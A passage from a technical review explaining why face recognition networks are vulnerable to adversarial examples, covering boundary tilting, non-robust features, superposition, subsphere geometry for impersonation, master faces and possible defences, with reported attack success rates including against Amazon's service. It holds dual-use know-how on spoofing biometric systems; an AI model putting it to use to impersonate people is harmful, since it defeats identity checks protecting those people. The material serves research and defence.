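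These figures suggest that separating people accounts for only part of the sensitivity. A gain of 0.0023 would be necessary only if the training set contained photographs of two different people that are 90° apart in the embedding but differ by only about 3 colour steps per value. Separately taken photographs hardly ever match that closely, even when they show the same person. The most likely exceptions are labelling errors in which nearly identical copies of a photograph appear under different names, and the loss then rewards a very large gain between them.

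Random noise moves face embeddings much less than the attack does. *Envisage* (2026), a system for previewing the results of nose surgery, includes a test in which random noise covered the part of the face due for surgery. ArcFace's median gain in 255 trials was 0.000006, and the highest gain was 0.000019. The attack's gain is nearly 400 times the median. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the noise covered only part of the face and the photographs were on a different scale.

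### Boundary tilting

If separating people does not require such a high gain, it must have another cause. One possible cause is a decision boundary that tilts in a direction along which natural images hardly vary.

In a simple example, two numbers, u and v, describe each image. In class A, u is close to −1, in class B it is close to 1, and in both classes v stays within 0.001 of zero. The boundary u = 0 separates the classes, and an attacker has to change an image by about 1 to cross it. The boundary u + 10v = 0 classifies every natural image the same way, because 10v stays within 0.01 of zero, so testing on natural images cannot distinguish the two boundaries. But an attacker can cross the second boundary with a change of about 0.1, nearly all of it in v.

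Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for linear classifiers. Let the data be normally distributed, with variance v_z in the low-variance direction and v_p in the direction the boundary originally faced. Tilting the boundary from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ changes this share of the answers:

(1/π) · [ arctan( √(v_z/v_p) · tan θ₂ ) − arctan( √(v_z/v_p) · tan θ₁ ) ]

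In their example, v_z is a millionth of v_p. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81°, or from 10% to 90% of a full tilt, changes only 0.2% of the answers, and it would change none if v_z were zero. If the boundary passes midway between the class means and the low-variance direction is at right angles to the line joining them, the distance from each mean to the boundary is proportional to cos θ. After the tilt, a change about one-sixth as large is therefore enough to push the average image across.

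Tanay and Griffin offered this as an alternative to the explanation suggested by the fast gradient sign method, that tens of thousands of tiny contributions add up. They objected that the natural differences between classes add up over the same pixels. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. The l2 norm of the perturbation that fooled the classifier on 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image. The change per pixel stayed about the same with 51 times as many pixels, so having many pixels is not enough to make a classifier fragile.

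They attribute the tilt to overfitting. With strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the classifier simple), the boundary lay halfway between the class means. When regularisation was weak, the boundary tilted along low-variance directions to fit the last few training images, which made the classifier much easier to fool.

Something similar could happen in a face network. Margin losses stay high for many photographs that are already on the correct side of the boundary, so training keeps reinforcing any pattern that separates people a little better, even one that barely varies in natural photographs. But Tanay and Griffin's proofs cover only linear classifiers, and a deep network's boundary can tilt in different directions near different photographs.

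*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. If it does, fooling an adversarially trained network should require changes that resemble natural variation. In the paper's experiments, training against stronger attacks brought the resulting adversarial examples closer to the natural images, which is consistent with the conjecture.

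### Steering an embedding to a chosen target

Impersonation needs a high enough gain toward one particular target. Moving the embedding by a small chosen amount v means solving J(x)δ = v, a system of 512 equations in 37,632 unknowns. With far more unknowns than equations, a solution normally exists for every v along the sphere, and the shortest one is no longer than ‖v‖ divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of J(x).

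Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) showed early on, in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, that such steering works on faces. Like the impersonation attack described earlier, their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), follows the gradient in small steps until the photograph's embedding is close enough to a chosen target. The target can be any embedding, including a template made from photographs of someone who was not in the training data.

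Rozsa and colleagues used the VGG Face network, which its developers had trained to classify 2,622 celebrities, and compared three ways of recognising people with it. The end-to-end system used the classifier's output. The other two took the embedding from a late layer and compared it with stored templates, one by straight-line distance and the other by cosine distance. Both of these systems had a threshold that accepted one stranger in 1,000. Twelve people served as attackers, six of them from the training data, with one photograph each. The researchers altered each photograph to impersonate every celebrity.

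Between 98.3% and 98.4% of attempts against the end-to-end system succeeded. All attempts against the two template systems succeeded, and the changes were slightly less visible by a measure of perceived similarity. The cosine system recognised ordinary photographs more accurately than the straight-line system, but even smaller changes were enough to fool it. Attackers from outside the training data did about as well as those from inside it.

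All three systems shared the same network, so the differences came from the decision rule. To fool the classifier, a photograph has to score higher for the target name than for the other 2,621, while a template system only checks whether one distance is short enough. The thresholds may also have favoured the attacker, because they accept one stranger in 1,000, while the classifier gives a stranger's photograph any particular name only once in 2,622 times on average. The few attacks that failed against the classifier mostly involved the same 41 to 45 celebrities, whom Rozsa and colleagues suspected the network recognised poorly in any case.

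The cosine threshold corresponds to an angle of about 32°, far narrower than the caps of 63° to 81° in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The narrower cap did not stop any of the attacks. However, VGG Face was not trained with an angular margin, so strangers' embeddings may have started at much less than 90° from the template.

### The objection that a smooth network may exist

None of this shows that a network trained to separate people has to be fragile. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that for common image collections a classifier could be both accurate and robust. (They are a different group from the one behind the face benchmark.)

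A collection of images is r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in the l-infinity norm on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the largest difference in any colour value is about 54 steps out of 255. The usual attack budget is 8 steps. Three other collections were also separated by much more than twice the usual budget, once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images had been removed from two of them.

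For r-separated classes, they construct a robust classifier. Let dist(x, X_i) be the distance from an image x to the nearest possible image of class i. Give each class the score

f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r

and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of class y scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation of size r changes a distance by at most r, and so changes a score by at most 1. The correct score can rise to 1 and the others can fall to 1, so no smaller perturbation changes the answer. The Lipschitz constant of each score is at most 1/r, and the classifier makes no errors on natural images.

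They also measured how sensitive trained networks are in practice. For each test image, they searched within the attack budget for the largest ratio of change in the output to change in the pixels, then averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of PGD:

| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Average local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 426 |
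| With a penalty on the gradient | 80.74% | 21.32% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13 |

The ordinary network is 16 times as sensitive as the adversarially trained one, so much of its sensitivity is avoidable. But the gradient penalty reduced sensitivity almost as much as adversarial training did, and its accuracy under attack was only half as high. All the less sensitive networks lost about 10 percentage points or more of accuracy on unaltered images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues attribute this drop to the training methods, partly because these networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the accuracy of TRADES under attack to 52.32% without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images.

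They did not measure separation in any face collection, but faces probably meet the condition easily. Apart from mislabelled copies, two photographs of different people will almost certainly differ by more than 16 steps in at least one of their 37,632 colour values.

The robust classifier is much harder to build for faces, because it needs the distance to every possible photograph of each person. A face system often has only one photograph per person, and raw pixel distance works badly in that case, as the experiment with 25 men shows. The system must also handle people who were not in its training data, so it has to learn in advance how anyone's photographs vary.

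A low Lipschitz constant K also gives only limited protection by itself. To guarantee that no perturbation of 8 colour steps per value moves a stranger into the 73.9° cap, K would have to be at most 0.28 / 1,552, or 0.00018. But then the embeddings of the two people in the gain table, whose photographs differ by 25 steps per value, could be at most 52° apart, and the system would match them. On those assumed numbers, a single limit on K could protect against perturbations of up to about 5 steps per value and still allow the two people to be 90° apart. To protect against larger perturbations and still allow that separation, the network's output would have to change slowly near real photographs and faster in the space between them.

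Training may fail to find such a network even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of classification tasks in which every task has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple algorithm always learns a classifier that is perfectly accurate when there is no attack. It proves that every learning algorithm, averaged over the family, has less than 51% accuracy under attack, where guessing between the two classes would give 50%. In these tasks, the sign of a single number always determines the class. The robust features also determine it, but through a rule that differs from task to task and cannot be inferred from the training data. The tasks are artificial, and it is not known how closely face recognition resembles them.

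For face networks, there is some direct evidence that the usual loss can coexist with lower sensitivity. Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, continued training ArcFace networks with an extra term. For a photograph s of one person and a photograph t of another, they first find a perturbation δ that moves the embedding of s towards that of t. The extra term is

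max(0, m + ‖f(s + δ) − f(s)‖² − ‖f(s + δ) − f(t)‖²)

This triplet loss uses the attacked copy as the anchor and keeps it closer to its original than to the target. It therefore applies to the space around the training photographs, a region the ArcFace loss does not cover.

Zhong and Deng then used all 13,233 photographs in LFW to impersonate five people, at a threshold that accepted one stranger in 1,000. Against the original networks, an iterative attack with a budget of 5 colour steps always succeeded. The extra term reduced its success rate to between 3.5% and 7.9%, depending on the training set. With a budget of 10 steps, the term reduced the rate from 100% to between 27.4% and 61.4%. It changed accuracy on LFW by at most 0.1 points.

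The attack took only about 6 steps at the smaller budget and 12 at the larger, so a longer one might succeed more often. LFW is also too easy to reveal a modest loss of accuracy, and on a harder test with video frames the networks lost between 0.1 and 0.8 points. Still, a few extra rounds of training that continued to minimise the ArcFace loss made the networks much harder to fool with this attack, so at least part of their original weakness was not necessary for separating people.

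## The view that networks rely on identity cues people cannot see

The training losses allow a network to be very sensitive to small changes, but that doesn't explain why training makes it so. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that natural images contain faint patterns that predict the class, on new images as well as training images. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns alongside the shapes that people see. A small perturbation can reverse the patterns while leaving the visible shapes intact, which changes the network's answer but not a person's.

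### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one.

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, which means that it correlates with the label.
- It is γ-robustly useful if E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, which means that the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget.
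- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Suppose two independent measurements describe each image. The first averages 40 in one class and −40 in the other, with a standard deviation of 40 within each class. The second averages 2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 1. Once scaled as the definition requires, the measurements have a usefulness of 0.71 and 0.89. Under a perturbation of length 2.5, these values fall to 0.66 and −0.22, so only the second measurement is non-robust.

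If both measurements are normally distributed, a classifier that uses only the first is right 84% of the time, and one that uses the best combination of the two is right 98.7% of the time. But the combination is also easier to fool with small changes, because it puts the average image only 2.5 from the decision boundary, compared with 40 for the first measurement alone.

Tanay and Griffin described this as boundary tilting and attributed it to overfitting, which would mean that the faint direction helps only on the training images. Ilyas and colleagues disagreed, and designed an experiment to test whether faint patterns also help on new images.

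### Training on images that look mislabelled

They took an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 and perturbed each training image until the network assigned it to a different class, chosen at random. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each perturbation had an l2 norm of at most 0.5, which is an average change of at most about 2.3 colour steps per value. They then gave each image the label of its new class, so the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. A picture of a cat, for example, might be labelled "truck".

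A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The figure was 87.9% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. The perturbations must therefore contain something that also occurs in natural images of the target class.

The perturbations could slightly change the visible shapes too, and Ilyas and colleagues note that Gabriel Goh did find a small effect of this kind. A second version of the experiment accounts for this by giving all images in a class the same wrong label. The visible shapes then predict the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing on the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes.

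Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random version on five collections of medical images. Accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They also found that adversarial training, which discourages networks from using the faint features, lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when they degraded the test images with blur, noise and similar changes, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the normally trained one 24.89%.

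### Training on "robustified" images

The converse experiment removed the faint features from the training set. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, Ilyas and colleagues started with an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values as it did for x. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. Any feature that the adversarially trained network ignores should come from the unrelated image, so it should not help a new network predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

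| Training | Unaltered images | Attack, l2 budget 0.25 | Attack, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images, not the training method, produced a good part of the robustness at the smaller budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, later rebuilt the images and found much less robustness. Under an l-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255, ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features.

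### From object classes to identities

These experiments used animals, vehicles and medical images. Extending the account to faces is an inference, but the definitions carry over easily. For a feature f with mean zero and variance one, take photographs a and b of the same person and define

ρ = E[f(a) · f(b)]

The same average is zero for two people chosen independently. ρ is the share of the feature's variance that lies between people, and ρ/(1 − ρ) is the feature's Fisher ratio, so ranking cues by usefulness is the same as ranking them by Fisher ratio. The cue is non-robust if perturbing one photograph within the budget can bring the average to zero or below.

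Fisher's ratio does not depend on how strong a cue is in the pixels. A faint skin-texture pattern that is very stable for each person would rank above the shape of the jaw, which changes with pose. If such cues exist, a loss that favors low intra-class and high inter-class variance rewards a network for amplifying them.

The direct test would be to perturb each training photograph until a face network matches it to somebody else, relabel it with that person's name, and train a second network on the result. If the second network recognised unaltered photographs of people outside the training set, faint identity cues would have to exist. If it recognised only people in the training set, the evidence would be weaker, because it might be using something other than their faces, such as a camera or compression setting shared by one person's photographs.

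Face embeddings do retain information of this kind. In *Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of two face networks. The classifiers could tell whether a picture was a still photograph or a video frame with 87.1% accuracy for one network and 93.3% for the other. They could also estimate, to within about 9°, how far the head was turned. These results don't show that the information affects matches.

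### Whether the faint patterns are real features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern useful for one kind of training need not be informative in general. They built image sets containing only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them with labels and with three self-supervised methods, which learn without labels by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images.

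On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, non-robust features kept 64.5% of the natural accuracy under training with labels, but only 7.4% when the network learned by matching altered copies and 14.1% when it learned by removing noise. Robust features kept between 67% and 88% under all four methods. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to a training method.

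The criticism matters less for face recognition than for the general theory. The standard face losses all use identity labels, so nearly every face network could still learn a shortcut that works only in training with labels. The networks would also share this shortcut, so black-box attacks could exploit it.

Another objection is that some adversarial examples involve no such feature. Preetum Nakkiran designed perturbations that do not transfer between networks, and found that they could not be used to train a good classifier. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs" and estimate how common they are. They take four other networks, which differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and measure how much the perturbation changes their average output. They count the perturbation as using features of the data if the output changes about as much as it does between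 natural images of the two classes, and as a bug in the attacked network if the output hardly changes.

On CIFAR-10, many successful perturbations were bugs when the budget was small, and most used features when it was larger. This measure treats transfer as the sign of a feature, so it can't show that features cause transfer. A separate, more convincing check applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the adversarial examples. The network still gave the target label for 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples but only 3.9% of those designed not to transfer, and it returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the latter.

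If face networks behave similarly, the smallest perturbations that fool them may be weak evidence of shared identity cues. Some of the tiny white-box perturbations in Yang and colleagues' face benchmark could exploit bugs in a single network. An attack meant to transfer to other networks would then need a larger perturbation budget.

### Features that share dimensions

A newer explanation looks at how a network stores its features. Many networks seem to represent a feature as a direction in a layer's outputs, and to hold more features than the layer has dimensions, a situation called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles. If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length one, the layer's output is h = Σ a_i v_i, and reading off feature j gives

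v_j · h = a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_j · v_i)

The sum on the right is interference. It stays small for natural images because they activate few features at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 400 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, activating each at a strength of 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading, as much as feature j adds when fully present.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks closely followed the number of features they stored per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested cause and effect in both directions, using small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. More superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

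For a real image classifier, they had only an indirect measure of superposition, the error of a second network trained to break the layer's outputs into separate features. That error was lower for adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they could not say how much of the vulnerability to adversarial inputs it causes.

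Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features to predict adversarial perturbations in an artificial task. Their predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the perturbations that PGD found. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Whether an attack transferred between networks depended on how similarly they arranged their features. The transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

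In transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class vectors also predicted which other classes a perturbation would raise or lower. The correlation was 0.89 when the researchers squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

On Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. Ilyas and colleagues instead treat brittleness as a property of the pattern in the image.

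Crowding among identities is probably not the main problem, although face networks look like an extreme case, with 10,575 people in 512 dimensions, or about 21 class vectors per dimension. The overlaps are still small. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035. The lowest average that Stevinson and colleagues report for their image classifiers is 0.06, and overlaps were already a weak predictor at that level. Crowding among facial features in earlier layers could be the main problem, but class vectors don't measure it.

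### Which cues face embeddings depend on

The most direct evidence on faces concerns spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad shading and the layout of the face, and high frequencies carry fine detail. People recognise faces best from frequencies of around 10 to 15 cycles per face, according to *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition*.

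Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, measured how much different spatial frequencies influence a deep network's comparison of two face photographs. They removed one band of frequencies at a time from both photographs and recorded how much the cosine similarity changed. In their example pairs of the same person, frequencies from 1 to 28 cycles across the picture had the most influence and those from 40 to 56 had little. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, applied the method to seven networks and 24,000 pairs and found that influence generally fell as frequency rose.

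So the networks depend most on a range that includes the one people use, which counts against the idea that they recognise faces mainly by invisible fine detail. This does not rule out faint cues, because the test measures how much a band contributes to the embedding, while an attacker exploits how strongly the network amplifies it. To first order, removing a band x_b changes the embedding by J(x)x_b, which depends on both the band's contrast and the network's gain for it. A band with a hundredth of another's contrast and 50 times its gain would show half the influence but be a far better target for an attack. Faint patterns can also be coarse, such as a slight change in shading across a cheek. Huber and colleagues also caution that the networks were not trained on photographs with missing bands, so they may respond to them unusually.

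The cues also vary between demographic groups. In most of the seven networks, low frequencies mattered more for African faces than for other groups, and high frequencies mattered more for Asian faces. When Huber and colleagues trained a network without African faces, its accuracy on those faces fell from 92.92% to 80.25%, and it relied even more on low frequencies to compare them.

If ordinary networks use faint cues, adversarial training should push them towards visible ones, and it does so for object classifiers. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) note that adjusting an image to raise an ordinary network's score for a chosen class only makes the image grainy, whereas doing so with an adversarially trained network makes it resemble the class. They found the same effect in networks made robust by adding random noise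 instead. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) describes the prevailing interpretation, that robust networks learn features closer to those of human vision. If the same holds for faces, impersonating someone against an adversarially trained network should require visible changes towards that person's features.

### The prediction that perturbations transfer

If the weakness comes from cues in the photographs, two separately trained networks should learn many of the same cues, and a perturbation made on one should fool the other. The networks could instead be sensitive in different directions if the weakness came only from the loss not constraining the embedding between training photographs.

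A perturbation made for one network can work on another even if their gradients are only weakly aligned. Let c be the cosine between the two networks' gradients for the same photograph and target. To first order, a perturbation along the first network's gradient changes the second network's score c times as much as that network's own best perturbation of equal length would. Two random directions among 37,632 colour values have a typical cosine of about 0.005. The impersonation attack in the earlier gain calculation needed 0.62 colour steps per value. To work on the second network, it would need about 120 steps per value at c = 0.005, which would ruin the picture, but only about 6 at c = 0.1.

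Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction on objects. They used one network to make the images with consistently wrong labels, then trained five architectures on them. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images, as one would expect if both the learning and the errors depend on shared cues.

Transfer of adversarial perturbations between face networks would fit this view, but similar architectures or similar arrangements of features could also cause it. A stricter test would use networks with different architectures, trained on different people. If perturbations still transferred, the most likely common cause would be something in faces themselves or in the way people photograph them.

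## The view that the region of accepted embeddings is itself too large

The explanations so far concern small changes to a real photograph. An attacker could instead create a new face that doesn't look like the target but whose embedding still falls inside the target's acceptance region. Kim, Paik and colleagues argue that the geometry produced by the training losses is enough to make this possible without invisible noise.

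A random embedding almost never lands in the acceptance region. The region is large only in the sense that its edge is about 20° from a typical stranger's embedding and that an attacker who can mix many faces together can approach it from many directions.

### How close a subsphere comes to any target

Suppose an attacker wants a face that looks male but matches a particular woman. The attacker starts with k directions on the sphere, all at right angles to one another. The weighted sums of these directions, scaled to length one, form a subsphere. On a globe, where the dimension d is 3, the equator is a subsphere with k = 2. The point on the equator nearest to any city lies due north or south of it, at an angle equal to the city's latitude.

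In general, to find the point v on the subsphere nearest to a target embedding u, remove the part of u that lies outside the k directions and scale the rest back to length one. If the k directions are the first k coordinate axes, then

cos²(u, v) = u₁² + u₂² + … + u_k²

The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and for a random u each of them has the same average, 1/d. The average squared cosine between u and its projection v is therefore

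E[cos²(u, v)] = k/d

With k = 128 and d = 512, the mean squared cosine is 0.25, so the cosine is typically about 0.5 and the angle about 60°. Kim, Paik and colleagues also derived the distribution of the squared cosine, which is a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. Under this distribution, about 95% of random targets lie between 56° and 64° from the subsphere. These angles are within the 70° cap, whose edge is at a cosine of 0.342, so nearly every target has an accepted point on the subsphere.

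Each of the 128 directions is typically almost at right angles to the target. But the directions are also almost unrelated to each other, so their squared cosines with the target add up, and the best mixture of them is a match.

For the average squared cosine to reach the square of the match threshold τ, the attacker needs

k ≥ dτ²

For τ = 0.342 and d = 512, the condition requires 60 dimensions. At k = 60, about half of all random targets have an accepted point on the subsphere. At k = 100, the number Kim, Paik and colleagues used in their attacks, more than 99.9% do. Their tests also used lower thresholds, which require fewer dimensions. One ArcFace network needed 31 at its best threshold for LFW and 18 at its best threshold for AgeDB.

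Real embeddings are not uniformly random, so the researchers also measured the angles for photographs from three face collections. The average angle agreed with the formula for random subspheres, but for subspheres built from faces it was smaller than the formula predicts at every k they tried.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The k/d formula is a theorem about spheres, so it holds whatever the network has learned. It does not show that the point v corresponds to a picture of a face, or that such a face would look male. If a network placed only photographs of one person inside each cap, any picture at v would have to look like the target.

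Kim, Paik and colleagues therefore conjecture that, for attributes such as apparent gender or race, there is a subsphere on which nearly every point belongs to a face with that attribute. To test this, they used FairFace, a collection of about 110,000 faces labelled by apparent gender, race and age. For one group at a time, such as men, they found the directions in which the embeddings varied most. They then used an inverse network, which turns an embedding back into a picture, to produce faces from these directions and from mixtures of them. The faces produced from mixtures generally kept the attribute.

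The conjecture requires men's embeddings to contain a subsphere, not just to lie near one another. Leroy and colleagues found that the embeddings of men and women form separate groups, but such a group need not contain a subsphere. A subsphere contains the opposite of each of its points, so the embeddings of some male-looking faces would have to be 180° apart, although those of real strangers are about 90° apart.

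The evidence for this conjecture is mostly images, and it has gaps. Some faces generated for the age group 0 to 9 did not look that young, and some generated for people wearing hats had no hat. One of the three inverse networks generated almost only white men, whichever group the directions came from. Kim, Paik and colleagues think this network was unsuited to embeddings of length one, but the result shows that a face's appearance depends on the inverse network as well as on the embedding.

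Another conjecture, which matters when the attacker does not have the target's network, is that some set of face pictures can serve as a common coordinate system for different networks. If two networks each mix their embeddings of these pictures with the same weights, and each mixture is turned back into a face, a third network should accept the two faces as the same person. Kim, Paik and colleagues tested this with 10,000 random sets of weights. Almost all pairs of faces matched when the pictures came from an attribute's subsphere, more than half when they were randomly chosen faces, and hardly any when they were random pixels.

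### How often the artificial faces matched

An attack counted as successful if the artificial face matched the target photograph and a classifier judged that the face had the intended attribute. None of the target photographs had that attribute. The ranges below cover different attributes, photograph collections and inverse networks.

| Network under attack | What the attacker had | Target photographs | Success rate |
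|---|---|---|---|
| Open ArcFace network | The network's weights | LFW, AgeDB, FairFace, frontal and profile pairs | 80.2–99.9% |
| Open transformer trained with AdaFace | Similarity scores | LFW, AgeDB, frontal and profile pairs | 58.5–100% |
| Amazon's service, threshold 0.8 | Confidence scores | LFW and FairFace | 66.6–93.9% |
| Amazon's service, threshold 0.99 | Confidence scores | LFW and FairFace | 0–13.7% |
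| Amazon's service, threshold 0.8 | Confidence scores | 500 celebrities | 92.0–99.2% |
| Amazon's service, threshold 0.99 | Confidence scores | 500 celebrities | 8.6–41.0% |

In the white-box tests, most failures occurred because the artificial face did not look as intended. In one test on AgeDB that aimed for Asian-looking faces, every artificial face matched its target, but the classifier did not label about a fifth of them as Asian.

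Artificial faces also matched targets that were not faces. At thresholds suited to LFW, they matched 12% to 58% of flower photographs and 61% to 92% of pictures made of random pixels, depending on the networks. This fits the theorem, which depends on where the target's embedding lies, not on what the picture shows.

The geometry of another network was often not enough to fool Amazon's service. Without the service's scores, faces computed on an open network succeeded against 24% to 48% of LFW photographs at the 0.8 threshold, but against at most 0.01% of FairFace photographs. With the scores, the best results on FairFace were above 90%. Most people in LFW are white and most in FairFace are not, and Kim, Paik and colleagues suggest that networks differ more in how they arrange faces that were rare in their training data. An ordinary PGD attack transferred between two open networks also did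 much worse on FairFace, with a success rate of 5.3% compared with 87.6% on LFW.

In most of these tests, the artificial face had to match the same photograph it was computed from. Matching another photograph of the same person is harder. With k = 100, the artificial face has a typical cosine of 0.44 with the target photograph. In one of the ArcFace networks Leroy and colleagues measured, the average cosine between a photograph and the person's template was 0.71. If the target photograph has that cosine with its template, the artificial face should have a cosine of about 0.44 × 0.71 = 0.31 with the template, an angle of 72°. This is outside a 70° cap but inside the 76° cap that suits LFW.

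### Possible defences and their costs

The condition k ≥ dτ² suggests raising either the dimension d or the threshold τ. Doubling the dimension to 1,024 would raise the required k from 60 to 120 at the same threshold. Kim, Paik and colleagues point out that a higher dimension increases the resources needed for training, computation and storage, and that current models use between 128 and 1,024 dimensions.

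Adding dimensions helps only if the threshold τ stays fixed. Cosine similarities between different people's embeddings shrink as the dimension d grows, so an operator could lower the threshold without accepting more false matches. If embeddings were uniformly random and the operator kept the false match rate at one in a million, dτ² would stay at about 22 however large d became.

Raising the threshold of an existing network rejects too many genuine users, so Kim, Paik and colleagues trained a prototype with tighter classes. Their version of the ArcFace loss applied a margin to the wrong classes as well as the correct one, replacing cos θ_j with cos(θ_j − m) for each wrong class j, and compared embeddings separately on two randomly chosen halves of their dimensions. The prototype's threshold was between about 0.3 and 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for the ordinary networks. On LFW, the share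 of artificial faces that matched fell from at least 96.7% on two ordinary networks to between 2.5% and 15.5% on the prototype.

The fall is much larger than the geometry predicts, so it is weaker evidence for tight classes than it looks. Even at a threshold of 0.4, the formula requires only 82 dimensions and the attack used 100, so about nine in ten random targets should still have had an accepted point. The prototype's scores may also have misled the attacker, who combined them with the geometry of a different network. Kim, Paik and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the attack's failure on some adversarially trained networks.

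An operator could also add noise to the scores or return only "accept" or "reject". Noise makes the system less accurate. One argument against withholding scores is that it may conflict with the right to an explanation in European law, though an explanation need not include a raw score. Neither measure stops an attacker who has the network's weights, or one whose adversarial faces were made using another network and also work on this one.

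### Master faces

Kim, Paik and colleagues make a new face for each target, whereas a master face is a single face that a system accepts as many different people. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) searched for such faces with an image generator and three face networks. In some cases one face matched more than 20% of the people in LFW, and sets of nine matched between 40% and 60%.

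In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues suggest that master faces lie in crowded parts of the embedding space. All eight of their main examples looked male, and six looked like children or elderly men, age groups scarce in the training data.

A crowded region can contain a master face even if the people in it rarely match one another. In the earlier model of group resemblance, each member has a cosine of 0.4 with a common direction, an angle of about 66°, but two members are typically 81° apart and seldom match. A face embedded exactly on the common direction would be inside all of their 70° caps.

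A point in the accepted region may not correspond to any realistic picture. For one network, Shmelkin and colleagues found nine points that together lay within matching distance of about 92% of the people in LFW. The pictures they generated from these points each matched at most about 2%, and a face detector found a face in only two of the nine.

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the published master faces on six newer networks, all trained with margin losses or closely related ones. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, about as many as an ordinary stranger's face would. Shmelkin and colleagues had reported 17% to 22% at the same false match rate for people they had not used in the search.

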